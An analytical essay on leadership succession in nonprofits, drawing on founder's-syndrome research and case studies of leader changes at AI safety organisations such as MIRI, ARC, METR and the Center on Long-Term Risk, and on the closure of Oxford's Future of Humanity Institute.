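Research on Japanese nonprofits seems to contradict Bridgespan. *Founder's Syndrome in NPO Business Succession* (Yokoyama, Komuro and Yamamoto, 2023) analysed a questionnaire sent to organisations that had already changed leader. The more influence the founder still had, the worse the organisation had done since the change. *Conditions for Eliminating or Mitigating Founder's Syndrome in Nonprofit Organizations* (Yokoyama and Togo, 2024) reports that the survey covered 547 nonprofits and that, in an earlier analysis of the same data, the founder's remaining influence did more harm than any other factor tested.

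This sample is larger than Bridgespan's, and the researchers looked at more than money. According to a project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, the outcomes in the earlier analysis included growth in revenue and staff, higher motivation, a stronger mission, and the organisation's present finances. But the answers about influence and about results came from the same questionnaire, so a respondent who was unhappy with the succession may have blamed the founder for it. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if a founder who had meant to stay out of the way stepped in because her successor was struggling.

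The survey is less useful to boards for working out how to prevent the harm. Yokoyama and colleagues reported that dividing work among more people reduced the harm, provided the organisation had a settled structure and gave its managers less discretion. But Yokoyama and Togo later wrote that the same analysis had not established what reduces it. A clearer division of duties may still be sensible, but this evidence is too uncertain for a board to rely on it to limit the harm.

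Santora, Sarros and Esposito (2012), in *Old founders never die, they just fade away*, describe a nonprofit founder who retired but refused to give up control. He created serious problems for his successor, and neither staff nor outsiders could tell who was responsible for what. Santora and colleagues argue that founders should let an organisation develop under its new leader. Formal retirement may not end a founder's control, though one case can't show how common such problems are.

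Companies provide better evidence of how a predecessor's presence affects a successor. Quigley and Hambrick studied 181 changes of chief executive in computer hardware, software and electronics. While the predecessor chaired the board, new chief executives sold fewer businesses, changed spending less and lost fewer of the senior managers they had inherited. Several of these changes increased in the first year after the predecessor stepped down as chair. Having the predecessor as chair also kept company performance closer to its earlier level, and prevented large gains more than large falls. These results held after Quigley and Hambrick adjusted for earlier performance and for signs that the board had wanted change.

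Founders may be an exception. In Schloetzer's data, share returns over the following two years were lower where a former chief executive who was not a founder stayed on the board. He found no significant link for founders, and suggests that they are more attached to the company's success. Spencer Stuart's *From founder led to founder inspired* (2024), however, reports that large American companies replaced 21 per cent of founders' successors within two years, compared with 16 per cent of all new chief executives. The founder had stayed on as chair in 45 per cent of cases, but the figures do not show whether those successors were the ones replaced.

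### How both results could be true

Bridgespan counted founders who held a post, while the Japanese researchers measured how much influence the founder had. Their earlier analysis adjusted for whether the founder was still in the organisation. The two measures differ because a founder can keep a post and leave the decisions to her successor, or give up every post and still get her way through loyal staff and board members.

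Two researchers could study the same successions and correctly reach different conclusions about founders who stay on, depending on whether they measure the founders' influence. Suppose that 100 founders stay on. Seventy of them raise money and leave decisions to the successor, and 60 of those successions go well. The other 30 keep making decisions, and only 12 of their successions go well. Another 100 founders make a clean break, and 65 of those successions go well. A researcher who asks only whether the founder stayed will find that staying is slightly better, with 72 successes against 65. A researcher who also asks how much influence the continuing founders had will find that too much does great harm, since the success rate falls from 86 per cent to 40 per cent when the founder keeps making decisions.

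A founder's methods can also survive a change of leader. Yokoyama and Togo describe a Japanese nonprofit that supports other civic groups. Its charismatic founder ran it almost as his own business, and the leader who took over in 2011 managed it the same way. Only the third leader, from 2016, gave the board a real part in decisions and involved staff in planning. Yokoyama and Togo call this succession successful because staff reported more motivation and a stronger sense of mission, though only four staff members answered. Revenue and the number of projects fell, so it would probably have counted as a failure on Bridgespan's revenue measure.

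### Right To Play and Teach For America

Two of the handovers that Tuomala and colleagues describe show how a founder's influence depends on the details of their post. Johann Koss had spent 15 years building Right To Play, a Toronto charity that trains teachers and coaches to educate children through play, into a $54 million organisation. He was travelling up to 300 days a year and wanted to give up daily management but remain involved. The board chair, Rob MacLellan, consulted an expert on corporate transitions, who said the handover was doomed without a clean break.

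The charity went ahead, but Koss and his successor, Kevin Frey, first wrote an agreement with help from outside advisers, which they nicknamed the "Magna Carta". It covered a two-year transition from August 2015 and gave Frey authority over the staff. Koss joined the board, managed relationships with funders and influential partners, and took part in strategic planning. The board chair would decide any disagreement the two men could not settle. If that failed, the dispute would go to the board's human resources committee, and in a deadlock to the full board.

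On the first day, Koss moved out of his office and Frey moved in. Koss stopped attending executive meetings and read the minutes instead. A coach met with both men, separately and together, over six months. The two sometimes disagreed, but Koss said no dispute reached the board.

Koss took time off, but when he came back to the office, people went to see him and he slipped into his old role. The coaching continued. When the charity moved its headquarters, Koss and Frey had offices side by side, which Frey called "really tough for the staff". MacLellan advised Koss to spend less time at the office, and Koss gave up his room, which became a lounge. After that, funders and affiliates took their difficult strategic questions to Frey. In autumn 2017 Koss took a job at an investment firm, which further limited his involvement.

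When Wendy Kopp, the founder of Teach For America, left to run the international organisation Teach For All, she became chair of Teach For America's board. She planned to mentor the two insiders who had succeeded her and to make the unwieldy 38-member board more useful. She later judged that becoming chair was a mistake. The new leaders needed an assertive chair, but when she was assertive she risked looking like an overbearing founder. The post also made her in effect their boss, which made it harder to mentor them, and she thought mentoring them was the most useful thing she could do.

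Teach For America had the combination that did best in Bridgespan's figures, a continuing founder with inside successors. At Right To Play, Frey seems to have come from outside, yet Tuomala and colleagues present his handover as a model. The combination therefore matters less than who could restrain the founder. Right To Play's chair could tell Koss to stay away from the office, but Teach For America's chair was the founder. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, also made its founder board chair.

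Both accounts come from the people involved. Kopp was judging her own role, not Teach For America's results, and the article appeared less than three years after Koss handed over. The accounts are good evidence of how an arrangement felt and where it caused friction, but weaker evidence of how it affected the charity's work.

### When staying helps

Tuomala and colleagues set four conditions for a departing founder to keep a role. The founder must be able and willing to stay involved, and the board must see a clear benefit. She must accept a different role and want her successor to succeed. The successor must be willing to work with her. These conditions depend heavily on goodwill, which a board can easily overestimate. A founder may sincerely promise to stay in the background and find after a month that she can't.

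A safer test is whether someone else has the power to stop the founder from interfering. This is normally an independent chair who will step in when staff take a decision to her instead of her successor. Even if the founder has no vote, a board of her friends may do little to protect the successor. Before offering her a role, the board should ask the successor in private whether they agree, and accept a refusal. An insider who owes her the job may find it hard to refuse, so the board shouldn't take a polite yes as proof of agreement. Outsiders can bargain more openly. When Jeffrey Bewkes became chief executive of Time Warner, his contract reportedly let him resign if his predecessor stayed on the board for more than a year.

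A founder who stays should also have a narrow role, and authority over staff should pass to the successor at once. Handing over relationships with funders can take longer. At the Drucker Institute, which promotes the ideas of the management writer Peter Drucker, the founding director included his successor in conversations with donors until the successor could take over. He moved out of his office, worked mostly from elsewhere as a paid adviser, and came in about once every six to eight weeks to meet people working on two projects he was finishing. A simple rule can also help. The founder of the Oasis Institute, which runs programmes for older people, agreed to take new ideas to her successor before mentioning them to staff.

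It is harder for a founder to keep her distance in a group of five who share a room. If she goes back to research there, she will sit beside people she used to manage, and one of them will be her boss. If she first took a few months away and then returned to a defined project, the new director would have time to make some decisions without her. The board should also set an end date for the role, or at least a date to review it, because it is easier to let an agreement expire than to ask a founder to leave.

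Staying makes most sense when the organisation intends to keep its direction and mainly needs the founder's contacts. If the successor has to change direction, the evidence from companies favours a clean break unless the founder will publicly support the change. Bill Milliken gave that support at Communities In Schools, an American charity that helps pupils at risk of dropping out. He moved to the board, continued to raise money, and used his moral authority to back his successor's new strategy. At the invented institute, a founder who still opposes selling tests could not give that support to a director appointed to sell them. She could introduce the director to the foundation before she leaves, but she should not join the board.

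## How have AI safety research groups handled a change of leader?

The table compares nine changes of leader at eight AI safety organisations, which is too few for statistical analysis. None of the organisations describes a change as a dismissal, and no leader died in office. Some leaders took jobs elsewhere, and others stayed but gave up management for research or strategy.

| Group and year | Why the leader gave up the post | Successor | Leader's role afterwards | What followed |
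|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2015 | Luke Muehlhauser took a research job at GiveWell, a charity evaluator | Nate Soares, from the staff | None announced | Research stayed the priority |
| MIRI, 2023 | Soares passed on the running of the institute | Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer | President and board member | Policy and public communication overtook research |
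| Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, 2023 | Holden Karnofsky wanted to work only on AI | Alexander Berger, co-chief executive | Director of AI strategy | New leadership team; new name, Coefficient Giving |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2024 | Paul Christiano joined a US government institute | Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC | Co-author of some research | Research plan continued; Christiano back in charge by September 2026 |
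| METR, which tests AI models, 2024 | Beth Barnes moved to research | Emma Abele, president | Head of research | Abele on leave from February 2025; Barnes now chief executive |
| PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, 2024 | Nora Ammann joined a British government research agency | Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić, from the staff | Board member | First board; later a new name, Principles of Intelligence |
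| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025 | Jesse Clifton came to doubt that its work did good | Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who led two of its teams | Part-time, helping with the handover | Narrower research focus |
| Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, by 2025 | Peter Wildeford turned to AI projects | Marcus Davis, co-chief executive | AI projects | New AI strategy team planned for 2026 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), 2025 | Wildeford turned to long-term strategy | Jenny Marron, a director there | Chief strategy officer | Three further promotions |

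Muehlhauser, Soares and Clifton did not found the organisations they led. Every successor in the table already worked in the organisation, so there are no outside successors against which to test the advantage that Bridgespan reported for inside ones.

These facts come mostly from the organisations' own announcements and staff lists, which makes failure hard to see. Groups announce orderly handovers, but a group that loses its director, then its main grant and then its staff often publishes nothing. If 14 of 20 handovers went well and all 14 groups announced them, but only one of the six failing groups did, a reader would count 14 successes in 15, or 93 per cent, when the true rate was 70 per cent. Departing and incoming leaders also tend to write the announcements themselves, before anyone knows how the change will turn out. So the table shows how groups arranged a change of leader, but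 it can't show how often such changes succeed.

### MIRI's new chief executive and its founder

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system act as people intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in the risks of AI. In 2013 it took up agent foundations, a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner with goals would behave, and in 2017 it moved to a research programme that involved much more engineering.

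Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, reported for the Future of Life Institute, an allied nonprofit, that Muehlhauser was leaving as MIRI's chief executive after three years to do research at GiveWell. Soares, who had been contributing to MIRI's work for about a year, took over. The handover brought no immediate change of direction, because the work on agent foundations had begun under Muehlhauser and stayed the priority for about two more years.

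By December 2020 the newer research programme had, in Soares's words, "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

In February 2023 Bourgon, who had worked at MIRI since 2012, began a trial as its head. MIRI made the change official in June and announced it in October. Soares became president and kept his board seat. Yudkowsky, already on the board, became its chair, and MIRI explained that in practice his views had already carried great weight in its strategy. MIRI's *Malo Bourgon* profile still listed Bourgon as chief executive in August 2026.

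Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had run the institute day to day for years. Bourgon thought more had changed, because Soares had still been in charge and had shaped the culture. He said the open pessimism of both the chief executive and the founder had been hard on the organisation, and he hoped to do better at keeping up morale.

The new strategy, which came soon afterwards, was to put policy and public communication ahead of research and to press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) presents the new strategy and the new chief executive as coinciding. Bourgon may therefore appear responsible for the change, especially as he had gained decision-making authority and wrote the strategy update. He also represented MIRI at a US Senate forum.

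But Yudkowsky and Soares had lost hope in MIRI's main research programme more than two years before Bourgon's trial began. They had no alternative until early 2023, when an interview that Yudkowsky gave in February and an article he wrote for *TIME* in March had a better reception than MIRI expected. New language models had also impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and well-known AI scientists began to warn publicly about extinction. Soares gave the new social and political openings as a reason for handing over the job of chief executive, since he thought Bourgon could make more of them than he could.

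The interview and the start of the trial fell in the same month, so dates alone can't settle the matter. The make-up of the board is better evidence, since Yudkowsky chairs it and Soares is a member, while Bourgon has no seat. A new chief executive probably couldn't have turned MIRI towards the public, or kept research first, against the two men's wishes. In 2025 they published a book for general readers on the dangers of superhuman AI, which would be odd if the new direction had been Bourgon's alone. The turn seems to have followed a change in the views of the founder and his colleagues, and the change of executive made it easier to carry out.

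One reader of the strategy update asked whether staff recruited for technical research could do policy and outreach work, which takes different skills. MIRI met this need partly by hiring new managers for research and for communications in 2023, and MIRI (2024) describes several new teams.

Some staff disagreed with the change of strategy. MIRI's research manager wrote in a dissent to the strategy update that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. In her view, government advisers and decision makers at AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon also disagreed among themselves about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget. Separate budgets avoid a quarrel over one plan, but a small institute with a single grant could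 hardly afford three research programmes.

MIRI's founder chairs its board, so it is unclear who there could restrain him. MIRI was not trying to reduce his influence when it made him chair, and he already had authority before then. It will not be clear whether that authority has passed from him to the position, a process Weber called routinisation, until someone else is chair.

Bourgon also did not have to ask the public for money for more than two years. MIRI (2025) explains that generous support in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserve, and that December it asked the public for $6 million.

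MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total was 57 per cent of the target, though still MIRI's largest fundraiser to date. More than half the donors were new, and they gave 38 per cent of the unmatched money. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million.

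Three sources supplied $14.5 million of the $16.3 million, or 89 per cent. Donors were willing to support MIRI under Bourgon, but Yudkowsky still chaired the board, so we can't tell from these gifts how much MIRI could raise without him. MIRI has changed its chief executive more than once, but it has never lost its founder.

### ARC, METR and a founder who came back

ARC lost its founder, Christiano, for about two years. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, and ARC began under him as a small group working on the theory of alignment. In 2022 it hired Beth Barnes and started a second project, ARC Evals, to test the abilities of the newest AI models. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would separate from ARC, and about two months later it took the name METR. PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR* reproduces the opening lines of both announcements.

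Christiano left in April 2024, when the US Department of Commerce named him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. By then METR had split off as a separate legal entity with its own leader, so only the theory group lost its leader. Neither group gave his departure as a reason for the split.

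Jacob Hilton became ARC's executive director. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton* profile, he trained as a pure mathematician and had worked at OpenAI on explaining how models produce their answers, so he could judge ARC's research as well as administer it. ARC kept its founder's agenda after the handover, and in 2025 it still described its goal in terms of its earlier report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training a model so that its answers honestly reflect the information inside it.

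ARC also kept publishing. One of its researchers wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. A staff member is hardly a neutral judge, but later papers and a public contest on estimation methods support the claim that work continued. Unlike the scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied, Christiano could still contribute ideas, and he co-authored some of this research, apparently before he returned.

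ARC paused hiring in April 2025 and expected to resume around August. The job advertisement gave no reason. ARC may have lacked money or people to supervise recruits, or the pause may have had nothing to do with leadership.

By September 2026 Christiano was executive director again, and Hilton had stayed on as vice-president of research. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including both men, and one person in operations. Christiano plans to find explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour, and use them to detect and correct behaviour its developers do not want. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, but argues that the attempt is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks that, if the plan fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within a year.

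ARC's staff kept publishing during those two years and its agenda stayed intact, a better outcome than research on young companies would suggest. But ARC expects to grow quickly now that its founder is back, and persuading people to join a project with a one-in-ten chance of success probably depends a good deal on their trust in the person who made that estimate. Funding may also have become easier to find in 2026, so the same growth might have come under Hilton.

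A second departure would be awkward for ARC. It counts its founder, Christiano, as a full-time researcher, but he also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. In his government role, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He is also one of three members of ARC's board, so he has a vote on any decision about the executive director.

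According to METR's *Paul Christiano* profile, he once advised METR and sat on its board but no longer has any connection to it. That distance has become valuable because, if the two groups had stayed together, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board would now be running an organisation that assesses AI companies' models, and outsiders would have good reason to question the independence of its results.

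METR's founder, Beth Barnes, stepped back from leading it and later returned. In 2024 METR announced that Emma Abele would move from president to executive director and that Barnes would become head of research. Abele had worked with Barnes since March 2023 and had helped to set METR up. She has been on leave since February 2025, according to METR's *Emma Abele* profile, though she still advises METR and sits on its board. METR's *Beth Barnes* profile now lists Barnes as founder and chief executive.

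If a successor leaves after a year, a founder who is still running the research can take over without a search or months of learning the job. Bridgespan's figures do not cover this advantage of keeping a founder on. But keeping her on can also mean the organisation takes longer to find out whether it can manage without her.

Bourgon has passed the three-year mark that Bridgespan used to judge successors, while Abele and Hilton did not reach it. But Hilton's group kept working until the founder returned, and he is still there. At an organisation this small, a short term may be weak evidence of how well the successor did.

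### When a leader stops believing in the plan

The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent s-risks, meaning futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. Jesse Clifton resigned in early 2025 after leading the organisation for about five years. He had become convinced that nobody can tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks will, on balance, reduce or increase suffering, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. He didn't think someone with that view should lead the organisation.

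The other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. So the centre faced a split as well as a vacancy, and a large part of its theoretical staff now doubted the centre's purpose.

Tristan Cook, who led the community team, became managing director, and Mia Taylor, who led the empirical research team, became interim research director. Both had started their careers as summer fellows at the centre and credited Clifton with much of their development. They wrote that they took his arguments seriously but still thought the mission should continue, and that their first task was to decide on a direction. Taylor gave herself four months to look at other options, so the centre could have faced a second vacancy within the year. Clifton stayed part-time, mainly to help with the handover, and spent the rest of his time at Polaris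 Ventures, a grantmaker, where he would lead its animal welfare grants.

The Center on Long-Term Risk did find a direction. Its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that it concentrated its research on the personas that AI models adopt and on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AI systems bargain with each other that leave no party worse off. It was asking for $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep twelve months of reserves. This suggests a functioning organisation with plans, though donors may not provide the money.

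MIRI and the centre both had leaders who lost faith in the existing plan. MIRI changed its strategy and kept its leaders, while the centre kept its mission and Clifton moved aside. This is partly because Yudkowsky and Soares doubted a method but still thought they could help, whereas Clifton doubted whether the centre's work could be expected to help at all. Another reason is that Clifton's board and much of his staff still supported the mission, so there were people with the conviction and authority to carry on.

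The drawback of how he left was that donors could read the outgoing head's detailed public argument that the work might do no good. But his successors could answer that argument more easily than they could have dealt with rumours, and he wrote that he still wanted people working on s-risks to succeed by their own standards. Few leaders explain their departure so fully. When a head resigns "to explore new opportunities", the organisation may have the same disagreement and never discuss it.

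### Founders who gave up management to work on AI

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped decide where much of the field's money went. From 2021 he shared the post of chief executive with Berger, who ran the organisation alone when Karnofsky later took a leave of absence. Open Philanthropy made that arrangement permanent in July 2023. Karnofsky wanted to work only on AI and had considered joining or starting another organisation, but decided to stay for the time being as director of AI strategy. He later joined the AI company Anthropic.

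The leave of absence gave Berger practice in the job, much as the four-month trial at MIRI did for Bourgon. Staff had already seen Berger do the job when he became sole chief executive. He then formed a new leadership team. According to Open Philanthropy, the team's most senior new member, Emily Oehlsen, rose from research fellow in 2021 to head of all the organisation's global health and wellbeing work in 2023.

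The handover did not put the funding at risk, because the money belonged to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna was president throughout, and said in the announcement that the couple had worked closely with Berger for many years. Berger was still chief executive after the organisation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Klemin, 2025, *Monthly Newsletter*). The organisation remained by far the largest funder in Manifund's figures for that year.

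The change could have mattered more for grantees. A group that had explained its plans to Karnofsky for years would have to explain them to someone else, and his successors might rank the risks differently. The growth of the budget doesn't show whether this happened, since a funder can give more in total and still drop some older grantees.

Rethink Priorities also went from two chief executives to one. Davis and Wildeford had run it together since 2018, and it had grown from two researchers to more than sixty staff. As background to the change, the organisation cited Wildeford's expertise and interests, its own prospects for growth, and developments in AI. Wildeford kept working on AI projects there and continued as chief advisory executive of IAPS, a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsored.

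Shared leadership makes a handover easier because the remaining partner already knows the funders and has authority over the staff. But it prepares an organisation for the loss of only one leader. Once Davis or Berger is the sole chief executive, the organisation needs a new deputy to have the same protection next time.

Wildeford's role at IAPS also changed in the second half of 2025, when the institute announced Jenny Marron as its new executive director (*The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*). Marron had been at IAPS for about a year and had previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Wildeford became chief strategy officer, responsible for long-term vision and research priorities, and three colleagues took over computing policy, daily operations and programmes.

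Marron also "leads" the mission, so her job is hard to separate from the co-founder's. If she wants to drop a line of research that he considers a priority, their job descriptions leave it unclear who decides. Before its founder handed over, Right To Play dealt with this problem by naming, in writing, the person who would settle disputes.

### Leaving for a government agency or a company

PIBBSS brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. Nora Ammann co-founded it and had led it since 2021. She had not thought of leaving until a programme head at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, encouraged her to apply for a post. AI safety groups are vulnerable to losing leaders this way because governments, companies and funders recruit from the same small pool of people.

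Two people replaced her. Nešić, who had run operations for about two years, continued to do so. Teixeira, who had joined as research manager only eight months earlier, took charge of all the research. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly split its director's job between management and research. A founder has often done both, and a small staff may have no one else who can. But the two new leaders then need a way to settle disagreements, especially over money, since neither can overrule the other.

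PIBBSS set up a board at the same time, with Ammann as one of five members. The new leaders answered to the board, which could replace them. But the board had no experience of overseeing PIBBSS when it took on two untested leaders, and Ammann, the founder, was the member who knew the organisation best.

Her new job could complicate that role, because ARIA funds AI safety research and is a possible source of grants for PIBBSS. She may know exactly what ARIA wants, which could help PIBBSS, but she would have to stay out of any decision about funding it. The announcement has no rule for this. Clifton's move to a grantmaker could create the same conflict, which boards can deal with by agreeing on recusals before the leader goes.

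The Centre for the Governance of AI lost its founder earlier, when Allan Dafoe went to DeepMind in 2021. Ben Garfinkel, one of its researchers, took over. The centre had been part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but became independent that same year. Like METR, it left its parent organisation before the parent's troubles could affect it.

### Adding a leader while the founder stays

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, added a leader without announcing any departure. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim to the new post of president, while its founder, Dan Hendrycks, remained executive director (CAIS, 2026). Kim came from xAI, where he had led work on the tools used to train its Grok models, so CAIS is the only organisation here to have hired a top leader from outside.

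CAIS presented the appointment as part of an expansion. On the same day, it launched the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organisation meant to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The institute has its own executive director, a former naval officer who also advised the Secretary of Defense, and a chief operating officer who once served as acting Secretary of Commerce. Both can build relationships with government that don't depend on Hendrycks.

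The appointment could still prepare CAIS for a later succession, whether or not anyone intends one. Kim can meet funders, make decisions and build a public reputation while the founder is there to vouch for him. A successor hired from outside usually has to do all this after the founder has left.

Much depends on whether Kim gets to make important decisions. CAIS says he will lead its research mission and strategy and its work with policymakers, which is most of what a chief executive does, but the announcement does not say what Hendrycks will hand over. If staff keep taking important questions to Hendrycks, Kim could spend years at CAIS and still be untested when he has to run it. To test him sooner, the board could do what Open Philanthropy did and let him run the organisation alone for a few months while the founder is on leave.

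## Why did the Future of Humanity Institute close, and what outlived it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and was its only director until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. FHI studied existential risks, dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential, and was among the first academic groups to count advanced AI as one. Its staff eventually discussed having someone else manage it, but by then FHI could no longer hire freely, and no one replaced Bostrom.

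Most accounts of the closure come from FHI's side. Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns that it is biased and incomplete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and several former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The philosopher who became chair of the faculty in 2018 declined an interview, and Oxford answered detailed questions in three sentences. Much of the case against FHI therefore comes from people who worked there.

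### Growth inside a philosophy faculty

FHI started with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, and three researchers besides Bostrom, its director. Bostrom looked for people who could work on questions with no settled method, and he tried to shield them from other demands. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. He guarded his own time as well. Tanya Singh held several senior operations posts in her five years there and was at times his assistant, but she told Ough she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times.

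Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability, became a bestseller in 2014, and larger grants followed. The institute's main early funders had given it roughly £4 million between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the second grant was the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, most of them not philosophers, and was larger than the faculty.

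Bostrom delegated research, letting senior staff form their own teams with wide autonomy. Allan Dafoe built one on AI governance, and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led the Research Scholars Programme, which brought in young researchers for two years at a time. FHI depended on Bostrom more for management and dealings with the university than for day-to-day research.

FHI's short contracts also made it vulnerable to a halt in hiring. Dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible, so new staff got contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30 per cent of them were offered an extension. This let FHI take a chance on unusual people. But if all 40 staff had been on first contracts and FHI could not recruit, only about 12 would have remained after three years, even with no dismissals.

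### The freeze and a resignation letter

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. It sometimes made exceptions after negotiation, but FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 the number of staff at FHI had fallen back to its 2017 level.

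FHI had trouble using money even after everyone had approved it. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had agreed to it. Early in the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. Philanthropists offered to pay for forecasts covering the whole world, but the expansion never happened because the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would have paid outside software engineers.

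FHI then tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford took this badly.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised the director's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that FHI had suffered because Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to invest in communication with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom considered it well meant, but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

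At an independent nonprofit, Cotton-Barratt could have taken the same complaint to the board in confidence. FHI's director, Bostrom, answered to the faculty, which was already in dispute with him, so any criticism of him that reached it was likely to be used against the whole institute. This is a reason for a unit inside a larger body to have a trusted outsider who can hear complaints about its head.

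### Seven months without a director

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. The email contained a racial slur and an offensive claim about race and intelligence. He published it himself with an apology. Some staff and outsiders thought the apology made things worse. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact colleagues or do any work for FHI. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties.

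During the suspension, staff asked the university what would happen to the institute. Ough heard that the university would not discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. FHI therefore had a director who was not allowed to act and no one else the university would accept in his place. Only Oxford could have appointed an acting director, and Ough does not mention one.

In these years senior staff considered several ways to save the institute. Bostrom could keep control of research while a chief executive took over management, much as MIRI's founder kept his influence when others ran MIRI. FHI could also join one of Oxford's colleges, move to the Faculty of Physics, or leave the university. None of this happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They suspected that the philosophy faculty had sabotaged the move to physics, though Ough reports no proof.

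It is unclear why the plan for a chief executive failed. One likely obstacle was the faculty's control over FHI's hiring, since an outside candidate would have needed a university contract. Bostrom could have chosen someone already on the staff, but the experienced people were leaving. Appointing a separate chief executive would have been easier in 2018, when FHI had just received its largest grant and could still recruit.

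In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer.

### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has said little in public. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The student newspaper's report, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* (Cherwell), has a different statement, which called the decision difficult and FHI's contribution important. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it. When he asked whether the 1996 email had played a part, the university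 said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

The order of events partly supports that answer. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public. It also began before Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in late 2022; many people around FHI had been involved in his planned philanthropy. Damage to the institute's reputation therefore can't have started the conflict, but it could have mattered at the end. The investigation kept the director away for seven months when somebody urgently needed to negotiate with the university, and any college or faculty thinking of taking FHI in had a new reason to hesitate.

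Bostrom and most of his former colleagues blame the faculty. Bostrom thinks its habits suited teaching ancient philosophy, where one lecturer replaces another after forty years, but not an institute that changed topics and recruited quickly. He said that by 2019 or 2020 the new rules were there "to throw sand into the gears". Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

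The freeze shows that the faculty was willing to let FHI shrink, but hostility isn't the only possible motive. A small philosophy faculty had to handle contracts, visas and accounts for an institute larger than itself. Sandberg, like the university, attributes part of the unspent money to the faculty's limited capacity for hiring. But capacity is a poor explanation for a freeze that lasted more than three years, because donors who gave £13.3 million could presumably have paid for more administrators.

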